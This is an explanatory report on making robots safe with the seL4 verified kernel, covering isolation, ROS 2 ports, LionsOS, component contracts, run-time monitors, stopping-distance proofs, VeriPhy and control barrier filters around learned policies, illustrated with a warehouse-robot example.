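seL4's developers state the main limit of this approach themselves. It works for properties that the arrangement of programs and channels can enforce, perhaps with the help of a few small trusted programs. The benefits shrink, they write in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, when a property depends on too many trusted programs or on very large ones.

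The quadcopter's mission computer was meant to have four properties: only authenticated commands reach the flight computer, the encryption keys don't leak, nothing else sends messages to the flight computer, and the camera software can't influence the flight. All four restrict what one program can send to another. If the encryption program is correct, isolating the programs from each other ensures nearly everything else these properties require.

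For the warehouse robot, "only the speed monitor can send commands to the motor driver" is a property of the same kind. Partitioning alone cannot guarantee that the robot touches people only at low speed, because that also depends on things like the brakes and speed sensors working.

Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that a compromised component can still do harm through the channels it is allowed to use. They propose combining seL4's isolation with a run-time monitor that checks commands, but they have tested this combination only in simulation.

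### Failures without an attacker

The Red Team's job was to take control of the aircraft or disrupt them. Nobody measured how often the sensors were wrong, how good the flight software's decisions were, or what would happen to a person standing in the way.

Several dangerous faults in the project involved no attacker. In the second phase, a communication driver on the quadcopter failed to clear its interrupt under heavy load, so the interrupt kept recurring, other programs fell behind schedule, and the quadcopter eventually failed. The team found the cause only two weeks before a demonstration. Another driver on seL4 made the clock run 33% slow, which disrupted several algorithms. If the warehouse robot's speed monitor used such a clock to reject reports older than 100 milliseconds, it would accept reports almost 150 milliseconds old.

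Programs written in Ivory, the memory-safe language, can still contain logic errors. Ivory prevents a program from reading past the end of an array by wrapping the index around to the beginning, so a program that tries to read the sixth waypoint on a list of five gets the first one. This is much better for security than reading arbitrary memory, but the aircraft may fly to the wrong place without reporting an error. Rockwell Collins warns that such errors can be hard to find.

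In a simulator, Boeing's engineers made the helicopter's software wrongly register that it had landed while it was still flying. The helicopter needs gentler control responses on the ground than in the air, so the software switched to responses that could not keep it stable in flight. The engineers had a more robust version of the landing calculation, but they left it out of the real flights because demonstrating a failure near the ground was too risky, even with a safety pilot. They attributed the simulated error to an attacker, but a broken sensor could have the same effect, and isolation would not help in that case.

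The test flights relied on people for safety. The helicopter's pilot could override the computers at any time, and the quadcopter had a separate radio control that bypassed the mission computer. The flights are therefore not evidence that the aircraft would have been safe without these precautions.

The designers also assumed that every command from an authorised user is legitimate, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to limit in advance what a legitimate user may do with a military aircraft. An authorised order to crash into a crowd would therefore have met the security requirements. A warehouse robot's speed monitor, by contrast, has to block an order to drive into someone at full speed, even one from the owner.

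## Running robot software and drivers on seL4

Linux ran the camera software and the flight recorder on the rebuilt HACMS helicopter's mission computer, while the most critical programs ran outside Linux. Most robots depend on Linux far more heavily. A typical robot runs ROS 2, perception, planning and often motion control on an operating system that provides files, network connections and device drivers, none of which seL4 provides.

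### Why ROS 2 doesn't simply run on seL4

*Securing ROS Systems with seL4*, by Studer, Pavey and colleagues, describes how the requirements of ROS differ from what seL4 provides. ROS consists mostly of C++ code for Linux, and seL4 supports C++ only partly. ROS 2 nodes exchange messages over network connections using the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard for publishing and subscribing to data, while programs on seL4 use shared memory or the kernel's own channels. The default DDS library also needs POSIX-style threads. POSIX is the standard for operating-system functions that Linux largely follows.

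Programmers can write the missing functions. A harder problem is that ROS systems can change while they run. If a technician connects a laptop and starts a node that publishes movement requests, ROS finds the node and delivers its messages to every subscriber. On seL4, the designer normally fixes the list of programs and channels in advance, and the integrity theorem depends on that list. The laptop's node would have no channel to the motion controller.

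A builder can keep ROS 2 in a Linux virtual machine or port its nodes to run directly on seL4.

| | All of ROS 2 in one Linux virtual machine | Nodes ported to seL4, each as its own program |
|---|---|---|
| What a node has to trust, besides seL4 | All of Linux and every other node | The ported messaging library and the drivers it uses |
| What the builder loses | Some speed, and direct access to devices unless the designer grants it | Most existing ROS packages, much of the C++ standard library and, so far, DDS's own message security |
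| What isolation remains | Between the virtual machine and everything outside it | Between every two nodes, except through the channels they have |

When everything runs in one virtual machine, seL4 does not isolate the programs inside it from each other, which is why the warehouse robot's learned policy could forge the person detector's reports. DDS has a security extension that signs and encrypts messages, but the keys are in the memory of the same Linux system, so an attacker who takes over Linux can read them.

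Moving the detector into a second virtual machine prevents the forgery and keeps existing ROS code usable, but each extra copy of Linux takes memory and processor time.

### Robots with ROS or other autonomy software on Linux

DornerWorks, an American company that builds systems on seL4, and the US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center retrofitted an unmanned vehicle in 2024. They started with a single virtual machine, moving the vehicle's ROS software into Linux on seL4. Programs outside Linux filtered the radio and monitored network traffic, and the team hid devices from Linux that it didn't need. The retrofit worked on the vehicle, and a red team failed to break it. Studer and colleagues don't describe the red team's methods or say how long it had, so this is weaker evidence than the six-week HACMS assessments.

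They acknowledge that Linux still had direct access to the CAN bus, the network that carries commands between a vehicle's controllers. The programs for vehicle control and the safety lights also shared the virtual machine with less trusted autonomy software, so a fault in that software could have made the vehicle hit someone without breaking any rule that seL4 enforced. The vehicle also had an x86 computer, and no proof covers seL4's support for virtual machines on x86.

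The team's planned design puts a firewall in front of the CAN bus and runs vehicle control and the lights outside the virtual machine. If an attacker compromises Linux, the vehicle can "limp home" under remote control or by retracing its route.

*Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) describes the first result of INSPECTA, a project led by Collins Aerospace in DARPA's PROVERS programme. The team ran RapidEdge, software that lets several drones carry out a mission together, without changes in a Linux virtual machine on seL4. They tested it on a real board with simulated drones. The simulated drones completed a surveillance mission and behaved as the drones had in an earlier flight demonstration.

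RapidEdge needs several processor cores, but seL4's multikernel wasn't ready, so two of RapidEdge's applications ran on the simulation computers instead. Even with Collins' resources, the project hit the same single-core limit as the warehouse robot.

Boeing started the same way with the helicopter, and seL4's developers saw no security gain in that step. Cofer is more positive because the virtual machine has only one interface to the outside, which gives attackers fewer ways in. Collins plans to add firewalls and a behaviour monitor outside Linux, which should help more than moving Linux into the virtual machine.

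### Nodes that run directly on seL4

In a second round, DornerWorks ported micro-ROS, a reduced version of ROS for small processors, and a matching DDS library. The team moved several nodes out of Linux and used them with a simulator. Its test system had nodes for reading a joystick, calculating position, logging and remote control. The missing pieces included message security, better file storage, the C++ standard library and drivers for robot hardware.

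Hari Hara Naveen announced a separate port of micro-ROS on the seL4 developers' mailing list in June 2026. In *RFC*, Naveen (2026) mentions having no previous experience with operating systems or ROS, which suggests that basic ports have become fairly easy. In the demonstration, nodes running directly on seL4 exchange "ping" and "pong" messages. The messages pass through a ROS agent that still runs in a Linux virtual machine, according to the design notes posted under the username johan511.

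The port has no timer yet, so a node wakes up only when a message arrives. The warehouse robot's speed monitor couldn't work this way, because it has to wake up and slow the robot down when reports stop arriving.

ARSENAL, a project by Trusted Science and Technology for the Army's robotic ground vehicles, pursues both routes. One version runs ROS 2 on a reduced Linux on top of seL4. The other runs ROS 2 and DDS directly on seL4, keeping functions such as remote control and dropping others such as visualisation. According to the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, the team has a proof of concept for each version but still has to finish the integration, add the security functions and demonstrate the result.

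ARSENAL was on the seL4 Summit (2026) programme for 2 September, next to a DornerWorks talk that included a demonstration of seL4 on the Throwbot 3. Police and soldiers throw this small robot into a building and steer it remotely. The main risk is that somebody carries it off and takes it apart, and DornerWorks uses seL4 to protect its controls and data. These are security goals rather than safety goals, because a robot light enough to throw is unlikely to injure anyone by driving into them.

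### Production cars

NIO's electric cars are probably the largest civilian deployment of seL4. NIO first used it in the ONVO L60 in 2024 and has since extended it to other models. Heiser writes that NIO's seL4-based system, SkyOS, controls the cars, and NIO describes SkyOS as a complete stack of hypervisor, operating system and middleware for vehicles. Neither says whether the brakes, the steering or only less critical functions depend on seL4. The cars are good evidence that a manufacturer can ship seL4 in volume, but without that information they can't support a claim about braking or steering.

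NIO is also unusual in having built its own operating system on seL4. According to Heiser, most successful deployments came from companies that worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university, UNSW. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers seem to have abandoned a number of seL4 projects after a few years, and attributes this to the amount of expertise the kernel demands.

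### LionsOS

LionsOS is an operating system for devices such as drones, cars and medical equipment. It consists of small programs that each have one job and run in isolation on seL4. Its architecture is static. The designer lists the programs, their shared memory and their channels in a file, and a tool from Microkit, the framework LionsOS runs on, generates the capabilities from that file.

LionsOS divides work such as networking among separate components. The driver only translates between one model of network card and a standard interface. A "virtualiser" shares the card among programs and decides which may send first, and a copier gives each program its incoming packets. If the warehouse robot has to send fault reports before it uploads its logs, the designer changes only the virtualiser for outgoing traffic.

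The drivers are much smaller than their Linux equivalents.

| Hardware | Linux driver, lines | LionsOS driver, lines |
|---|---|---|
| i.MX8, 1 gigabit per second | 4,775 | 569 |
| S905X3, 1 gigabit per second | 10,678 | 397 |
| x86, 10 gigabits per second | 3,019 | 668 |

A second-year student wrote the i.MX8 driver less than 18 months after writing her first program. Comparing the line counts of LionsOS and Linux drivers isn't entirely fair, because LionsOS does some of a driver's work in other programs and the Linux drivers may support more features. But on the S905X3, the LionsOS driver, both virtualisers and the copier total 758 lines, a fourteenth of the length of the Linux driver.

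Small programs also reduce the amount of code that has to be correct. A sales terminal built on LionsOS has about 3,100 lines of trusted code. Another 66,000 lines, mostly network protocols and remote file storage, can fail without breaking the isolation between programs. Verifying the trusted code would cost about $1.1 million at the $350 a line spent on seL4's original verification.

Heiser and colleagues tested the usual objection to this design, which is that constant switching between programs makes it slow. On a single core of an Arm board, LionsOS handled a full gigabit per second of network traffic with about a third of the processor to spare, while Linux used up the core at about 500 megabits per second.

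LionsOS still lacks much of what a robot builder needs. The native drivers that its team listed in 2025 include serial ports, Ethernet and storage, but not cameras or the CAN bus. For other devices, LionsOS can run a Linux driver in its own virtual machine. Heiser advises against this for safety-critical devices, because such a driver relies on all of Linux. The motors are clearly safety-critical, and so is the camera if the robot speeds up whenever the camera shows nobody nearby.

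Releases in August 2026 filled some of the gaps. Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2026) announces IOMMU support in Microkit and a LionsOS library for programs that need POSIX functions. The library should make ROS easier to port.

### What people have verified above the kernel

Microkit's run-time library has only about 300 lines of C, but every program built with Microkit uses it. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) describes how they checked the library with Z3, a solver that automatically decides whether a logical formula can be true. Their tool, Gordian, combines a function and its specification into a formula that can be true only if some input makes the function violate the specification. If Z3 shows that no such input exists, the function meets its specification. The programmer can repeat the check after each change without rewriting a proof by hand.

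The most important part of the library is a loop that waits for messages. The proof shows that the loop never ends, that it runs the right part of the program for each message, and that it never reacts to a message nobody sent. In the warehouse robot, the speed monitor would process a "clear" report only if one had arrived.

Weibel and colleagues also translate the designer's file into capDL, for seL4's verified start-up program, and check each translation. An error there could give Linux access to the robot's motors. The chain of proof still has gaps. The solver uses a simplified description of seL4, and as of 2024 nobody had proved that it agrees with the kernel's real specification. The team also copied the library's specification by hand from one language into another.

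Galois, the company behind the Ivory language, verified an Ethernet driver for a system already in use. Michal Podhradsky explains in an seL4 Foundation abstract that the schedule was too tight to write a new driver, so the team checked the existing C code with CN, a tool from the University of Cambridge. The team also had to model the network card from its datasheet, and it replaced seL4's calls with minimal descriptions.

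That model is a weak point because, as Liam Murphy of UNSW warns, datasheets are often incorrect or incomplete. If a datasheet gives two commands in the wrong order, a driver that follows it can be verified and still lock up the card. Murphy's group instead derives the description of a device from its hardware design, using an open-source chip. This is much more convincing, but a robot builder can't do it for a camera or motor controller whose manufacturer keeps the design secret.

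The same group is developing Pancake, a language for writing drivers that are easier to verify, and expects to finish verifying LionsOS in 2027. Alain Kägi of Lewis & Clark College has verified a C implementation of UDP, a simple network protocol, in Isabelle/HOL.

Two other checks concern communication between programs. On a computer with several cores, one core may see another's writes to memory in the wrong order. The queue could then show that a new speed command has arrived before the command itself is visible, and a program could read the old one. Trustworthy Systems corrected the code that prevents this in its serial-port queue and checked the result with GenMC, a tool that explores the possible orders. Heiser and colleagues used SPIN, a similar tool that checks models, to prove that LionsOS's rules for waking programs can't leave two of them waiting for each other forever.

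### The 123 open-source libraries

A robot contains far more code than its drivers, much of it from open-source libraries. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced proofs about 123 such libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random input to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a specification and proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes makes the program crash.

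The proofs cover the compiled code for RISC-V processors. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report from the Russian technology news site OpenNET, puts their total length at about 180 million lines. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

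Proofs about libraries complement what a kernel does. If the robot's map loader crashes, seL4 keeps the fault out of the speed monitor's memory, while a proof about the library prevents that crash. But most of these proofs don't show that a library gives the right answer. A library for reading settings could turn 0.25 into 25 without crashing, and the speed monitor would then enforce a limit of 25 metres per second. The project went further in at least one case, proving that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows the published standard for that compression format.

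Proofs of this kind now take little enough effort that writing them is no longer the main difficulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the main difficulty now lies in specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a verification company and have an interest in making this argument, but the gaps in the Microkit and driver proofs support it.

### Contracts between components

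A specification for one program has to include what it expects from the others. A component contract does this with two statements, an assumption A about what the component receives and a guarantee G about what it does as long as A holds. Let E be the known facts about the hardware and surroundings, and S the requirement on the whole robot. The contracts establish S if

E and the other components' guarantees ⇒ Aᵢ, for every component i, and

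E and all the guarantees together ⇒ S.

Two components may depend on each other. For example, the monitor may rely on the motor driver's speed readings while the driver relies on the monitor's commands. To avoid a circular argument, each guarantee has to hold at a given step if the assumptions held at all earlier steps.

In the warehouse robot, two contracts might be:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
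|---|---|---|
| Person detector | Each image is at most 50 ms old when it arrives | It analyses the image within 30 ms and puts a time on its report |
| Speed monitor | The time on a report is when the camera took the image | It allows no command above v_set if the newest "clear" report is more than 100 ms old |

Suppose the detector's programmer records the time at which the analysis finishes. The detector still fulfils its contract and the monitor's code is still correct, but the time on the report can be 80 milliseconds too late. The robot may then drive fast based on an image that is 180 milliseconds old. If the robot and a person are approaching each other at 3.6 metres per second, they get 29 centimetres closer during the extra 80 milliseconds.

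Checking the contracts against each other exposes the mistake before the robot moves, because "puts a time on its report" doesn't imply "the time is when the camera took the image". The check would have missed the mistake if both contracts had only specified a "time".

seL4 makes this method practical. A proof about the monitor can treat the monitor's memory as its own, since the kernel stops other programs from changing it. On a system without isolation, each proof would have to consider every other program.

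### Can correct parts form an unpredictable system?

Rajan objected at the 2026 seL4 Summit that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". The time on the detector's report is one example, and the Microkit team gives another. Suppose the detector sends a notification to the speed monitor, but a diagnostic program with a higher priority than the detector keeps calling the monitor for its status. The monitor answers every call correctly but never gets to the notification. Each program meets its specification, yet the robot doesn't react to a person in the aisle.

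Weibel and colleagues therefore distinguish local correctness, which they proved for the Microkit library, from global correctness, which remains a long-term aim. A limit on the diagnostic program's processor time would solve this problem. To prove that it does, they would have to reason about scheduling, which the kernel specification they used didn't describe in enough detail. At UNSW, Junming Zhao is developing a logic for proofs about whole Microkit systems.

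Rajan is clearly right about a collection of separate proofs. Her objection is weaker against proofs that include the connections, because the second condition for contracts is a statement about the entire system. She wants people to verify how whole systems behave in normal, abnormal and hostile conditions, so she isn't arguing against proof.

The INSPECTA project's practical response is HAMR, a set of development tools led by Kansas State University. An engineer draws the system's components and connections in a modelling language and attaches contracts to them. HAMR then generates C or Rust code and the seL4 configuration, and engineers can use the same contracts for proofs, tests and runtime checks. In 2025, John Hatcliff presented HAMR with contracts for individual components. At the 2026 summit, he said that HAMR can now also generate monitors that check contracts for the whole system,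 and that AI agents can do much of the development work, with people reviewing it at set points.

A system contract for the warehouse robot could compare the camera's own record of when it took an image with the speed that the monitor allows. HAMR also supports a logic for requirements with time limits, in which an engineer could write

□[0,M] (image age > 100 ms → ◇[0,2] commanded speed ≤ v_set).

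At every step of an M-step mission, if the image behind the newest "clear" report is more than 100 milliseconds old, the commanded speed must be at or below v_set within two steps. A monitor checking this rule would flag the wrong timestamps on the detector's reports, even though neither component violated its own contract.

However, the monitor would detect a violation only when it occurred. That is early enough in a test, but in the warehouse the robot may already be too close to someone to brake in time. The monitor also checks only the rules that somebody thought to write. The engineer has to decide what the robot should do when a check fails. Stopping the wheels is usually safe, but an arm that freezes while pressing a crate against somebody may hold them there.

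## Proved controllers and run-time monitors

To prevent a collision, a monitor must reject a dangerous command while the robot can still brake in time, which requires a rule about motion. seL4's specification doesn't describe speeds, brakes or people, so the rule needs a separate proof that includes the robot's physics.

*Certified Control* (2021) gives two conditions for relying on a monitor: it is appropriately isolated, and its check is sufficient for safety. A verified kernel helps with isolation, but whether the check is sufficient depends on how the robot moves.

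### The Simplex architecture

Engineers usually combine three parts in the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance. A high-performance controller does the job well but has no safety guarantee. A simple safe controller only has to keep the system out of danger. A monitor selects which of them is in control. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this design to systems with neural networks. In the warehouse robot, the learned policy is the high-performance controller, and the safe controller just brakes.

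In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Lui Sha of the University of Illinois, who worked on the architecture in the 1990s, explains the idea with a sorting problem. In the example, engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A small program then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

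A robot's commands are harder to check because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. The monitor instead checks whether the safe controller could still recover after the robot carries out the command. If the warehouse robot could no longer stop in time, the monitor rejects the command.

The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal flight software is complex and was new when the aircraft was introduced. A second, simpler controller uses the control laws of the older 747, and the normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the simpler one can handle.

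Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to the other. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts this with safety filters, which adjust a command gradually. The robot's speed monitor is a simple filter, since it lowers a request for 2 metres per second to the current limit and leaves the rest of the command unchanged.

### What the kernel adds

Sha says that protection, timeliness and fault tolerance must be verified. Protection means that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple component. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) lists similar properties: the monitor checks every message, and no program can bypass the monitor or tamper with it.

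On the warehouse robot, the capability table makes the speed monitor the only route to the motors, and the integrity theorem protects the monitor's code and stored limit. Processor budgets stop other programs from starving it of processor time, which would be as dangerous as tampering with it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) notes that without an upper bound on reaction time, its robot would not be safe, because the control program might never run.

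A builder can get this protection without a verified kernel. Sha's group planned to put the safe controller on a separate reconfigurable chip, where operating-system faults can't affect it. This needs extra hardware, but many robots that use seL4 need extra hardware too, because seL4's proofs don't yet cover multiple cores or devices that write directly to memory.

Some monitors flown on real vehicles had strong proofs of their logic but weaker evidence about timing. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes monitors on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. A tool proved that the C code generated for the monitors was correct, but the team relied on randomised tests and measurements for the limits on running time and memory.

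### The stopping-distance rule

Suppose the robot moves at speed v and a person walks towards it at speed w. The robot takes time t to react and then brakes with deceleration b. It stops before they touch if the gap d between them satisfies

v·t + v²/(2b) + w·(t + v/b) ≤ d

This is the earlier detection-distance formula with v_set = 0, so it is stricter than the example guarantee, which allows slow contact.

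With b = 2 m/s², t = 0.1 s, w = 1.6 m/s and d = 1 m, the highest permitted speed is about 0.77 m/s. It changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption, with a measured gap of 1 metre | Speed limit |
|---|---|
| The values above | 0.77 m/s |
| The robot may still be accelerating at 1 m/s² until it reacts | 0.67 m/s |
| The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react | 0.59 m/s |
| The sensor may overstate the gap by 0.3 metres | 0.52 m/s |
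| The floor may halve the braking | 0.44 m/s |
| Acceleration, sensor error and weak braking together | About 0.2 m/s |

The second row comes from the more general rule that Mitsch and colleagues proved:

d > v²/(2b) + w·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·t²/2 + t·(v + w))

A is the highest acceleration the robot can choose before it next gets a chance to brake. If A is zero, this rule is the same as the simpler one, except in the case of exact equality. The proof holds for all values of these quantities and for robots that drive along curves.

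Now suppose that the monitor assumes b = 2 but the floor is wet and the real value is 1. A robot moving at 0.77 m/s then needs about 1.77 metres but has only 1 metre. It hits the person at about 0.42 m/s, above the 0.25 m/s that the example guarantee allows. The guarantee fails because the monitor's value of b is wrong for the wet floor, even though the theorem about the rule is still true, the monitor has applied the rule correctly, and seL4 has kept every other program out of the monitor's memory.

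Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version for slippery ground. The builder specifies the smallest fraction of normal braking that the robot might get, and the rule always assumes the robot will get only that much. The robot is therefore more cautious than it needs to be on a dry floor, but it leaves enough room to stop on a slippery one, provided the builder chose a low enough fraction. Another version allows for errors in the robot's measurement of its own speed.

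### Proving a program together with its physics

A robot is a hybrid system, meaning that its program makes decisions in separate steps while its position and speed change continuously. A proof about the program alone can show that it sends the command to brake, but a proof that the robot stops before hitting a wall must also include equations of motion.

André Platzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University developed a logic for such proofs, differential dynamic logic, and theorem provers for it called KeYmaera and KeYmaera X. Their simplest robot example drives along a corridor towards an obstacle at distance d. Its top speed is V, and at most ε seconds pass between two decisions. The model repeats these steps any number of times:

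1. If d ≥ εV, choose any speed v from 0 to V. Otherwise, set v to 0. (The robot may also stop when it doesn't have to.)
2. Reset the timer t to 0.
3. Let the robot move according to d′ = −v and t′ = 1 for as long as t ≤ ε.

The symbol ′ means the rate of change. The safety claim is

d ≥ 0 → [(control; motion)*] d ≥ 0

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A robot that starts on the right side of the obstacle never drives through it.

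The proof uses an invariant, as the seL4 proofs do. This invariant is d ≥ v·(ε − t), which means that the robot has enough room to keep its current speed until the next decision. If the robot has just chosen to drive, t is 0 and d is at least εV, so the invariant holds. If it has chosen to stop, the right-hand side is 0, and the invariant holds again. While the robot moves, both sides shrink at the same rate v, so it still holds. Because t never exceeds ε, the right-hand side is never negative, so neither is d.

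The model lets the controller choose any speed in the permitted range. The proof therefore covers every controller that obeys the rule in step 1, including a neural network that picks its speeds at random.

### From the model to machine code

A real robot may deviate from the proved model, either because its controller doesn't follow the rule or because its motion doesn't match the equations. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method that turns a proved model into two checks that run while the robot operates.

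The controller check asks whether the model permits the proposed command. For the corridor robot, it accepts a new speed v⁺ if

(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

If the check fails, the robot stops, which is the model's fallback. The physics check tests whether the robot has moved as the model predicts. Real motion never follows an equation exactly, so this check compares the new sensor readings with the invariant.

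When the physics check fails, the proof no longer applies to what the robot is doing. Mitsch and Platzer can still guarantee that the fallback is safe if they assume a limit on how far reality can differ from the model. They write that without such a limit, "safety guarantees are impossible".

This check wouldn't save the robot on the wet floor. Weak brakes have no visible effect until the robot uses them, and by then it is already braking as hard as it can.

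ModelPlex produces checks in exact real-number arithmetic, which ordinary processors don't have. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that the next tool, VeriPhy, closes this gap. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, connect the model to the processor in several proved steps:

- KeYmaera X proves the model safe and produces the checks and the fallback.
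- A second prover, Isabelle/HOL, supports a proof that the checks remain sound with 32-bit whole numbers. Each quantity becomes a range, such as "between 0.98 and 1.02 metres".
- The program is written in CakeML, a language whose compiler has a correctness proof, and the compiler produces machine code for Arm or Intel processors.

A comparison of ranges can be true, false or unknown. If the robot needs a gap of 1 metre and the measured range is 0.98 to 1.02 metres, the result is unknown, so the program brakes as a precaution.

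VeriPhy's guarantee assumes that the sensor and motor drivers work, and that the untrusted controller can't change the monitor's memory. seL4 could justify the second assumption. Bohrer and colleagues used a library of theorems about machine arithmetic from the seL4 project, but nobody seems to have combined VeriPhy's proofs with seL4's on one robot. To do so, someone would have to show that CakeML's supporting code works correctly on seL4 and that the monitor always finishes on time. The theorem also allows the program to exit if it runs out of memory, so the motor driver would have to stop the wheels when commands stop arriving.

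### Experiments with VeriPhy

Bohrer and colleagues tested the corridor program on a GoPiGo3, a small robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. It started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove at up to 25 centimetres per second. Each control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the distance sensor's software was slow.

One controller behaved correctly, and the other was designed to speed up near the obstacle. The monitor detected the faulty controller and stopped the robot. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot came to rest about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also stopped when the obstacle moved closer and followed when the obstacle moved away.

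This is good evidence that the machine code can run on cheap hardware without making the robot excessively cautious. It is weaker evidence for a warehouse, where the robot would be heavier and about eight times as fast. The sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time, with errors of up to 3 centimetres. The proof assumes the sensor's readings are true, so it offers no protection when the sensor misses an obstacle completely.

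The next version added steering and acceleration, but only in simulation. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proves that the vehicle obeys the speed limit whenever it is close to a waypoint. Another program has to choose waypoints that don't lead the vehicle into people. The safety proof took 279 manual steps and nearly 54,000 automated ones.

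Several automatic controllers and amateur human drivers drove a simulated car around three courses. There were no safety violations, and the automatic controllers' commands failed the controller check less than 5% of the time. The physics check failed about 4% of the time in the best case, at low speed on tight turns, and 66% of the time on a fast course at 29.5 metres per second.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. This is fair for the slower courses, but on the fast one the car spent most of the drive outside the theorem's conditions. The lack of violations there is test evidence, not a consequence of the proof. A better physical model would reduce the failures to meet those conditions but make the proof harder.

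### Control barrier functions around learned policies

Many recent safety filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. The filter requires

h′ ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach it. Among all commands that meet this requirement, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy asked for.

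Suppose the warehouse robot must stay half a metre from a shelf, so h is the gap in metres minus 0.5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that it can change speed instantly. With γ = 1 per second, it may move towards the shelf at no more than h metres per second. That allows 2 m/s at 2.5 metres from the shelf, 0.5 m/s at 1 metre and 0.1 m/s at 0.6 metres. A Simplex monitor would let the robot keep its speed for longer, then make it brake hard.

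If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the robot's speed may be at most h − 1.6. At a gap of 1 metre, this limit is −1.1 m/s, so the robot has to reverse. If there is a wall behind it, no command meets the requirement. A barrier function gives a guarantee only if someone has shown that a permitted command always exists.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these filters as fast and minimally invasive, and cites several that researchers have put around vision-language-action models, a type of learned policy. *VLSA* (2025) presents its filter as a plug-in layer, so the policy doesn't have to change. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (September 2026) and *VLPSA* (September 2026) deal with more of the robot's body than the gripper. This matters because the example guarantee covers any part of the robot that touches a person.

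Some hazards are hard to write as a formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) reports an experiment with a real arm handling a bag that could spill, using a barrier function trained from data instead of written by hand. In one test with a fixed sequence of movements, the unfiltered arm always lifted the bag and spilled its contents. With a filter that simply switched to a safe action, the arm lifted the bag least but could hardly move it along the table.

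The trained barrier removed the unsafe behaviour of a learned policy and mostly let the policy finish its task. In one set of trials, however, it sometimes pushed the arm into situations unlike those in the policy's training data, and the policy then succeeded less often. A trained barrier also has no proof comparable to those from KeYmaera X. If training has put the edge of the safe region in the wrong place, the monitor will enforce that edge even if it is isolated and always runs on time.

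### When stopping is dangerous

All the wheeled robots above have an easy fallback, because a vehicle that brakes on level ground usually stays where it is. A drone that stops its motors 20 metres up hits the ground at about 20 metres per second. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step to avoid a person can fall on them.

Machines such as drones and walking robots need a fallback that keeps controlling them. A drone could hover or land, but this depends on position readings, motors and enough battery charge. A walking robot has to keep its balance until it reaches a stable stance, so the proof has to cover the balance controller and the contact between feet and floor. This is much harder than proving that brakes reduce speed.

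A fallback can also be too complicated to prove safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and occasionally give unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions. A drone could apply the same idea by checking a complete plan for landing before it accepts each new command. If it can't find a new plan that passes, it follows the last one that did. The checker still has to predict the drone's motion correctly and finish in time.

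Stopping can be unsafe even for a wheeled robot. Mitsch and colleagues proved a rule that ensures "passive safety", meaning that the robot isn't moving if a collision occurs. A robot that stops just in front of a forklift meets this definition.

They therefore also proved a stricter version, "passive friendly safety", in which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. Suppose a forklift travels at 3 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², and has a driver who takes a second to react. The driver needs 3 metres to react and 2.25 to brake, so the robot must keep an additional 5.25 metres away. This works only if the driver notices the robot and tries to stop.

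### What the rule has to measure

The gap d must be the distance to the nearest part of the robot. If the monitor measures 1 metre from the base but an arm extends 0.8 metres towards the person, the real gap is 0.2 metres. The speed limit is then about 0.04 m/s instead of 0.77 m/s.

The sensor also has to detect the person. An error margin of 0.3 metres allows for a slightly wrong distance, but not for a person hidden behind a pallet or missed by a learned detector. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to cases where the robot can't fully observe its state. Mitsch and colleagues have a version for limited sensor coverage, in which the robot isn't responsible for things that approach from outside its view, as long as it stays within the region it can see. This doesn't protect someone who steps out from behind a shelf, though it may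 be a reasonable way to divide responsibility between cars.

The rule also has to match the hazard. A stopping rule assumes that contact with a motionless robot is harmless, which is roughly true of a smooth, cool gripper but not of one holding a hot pan or a sharp knife. A person who walks into the knife gets hurt even though the robot has stopped, as proved.

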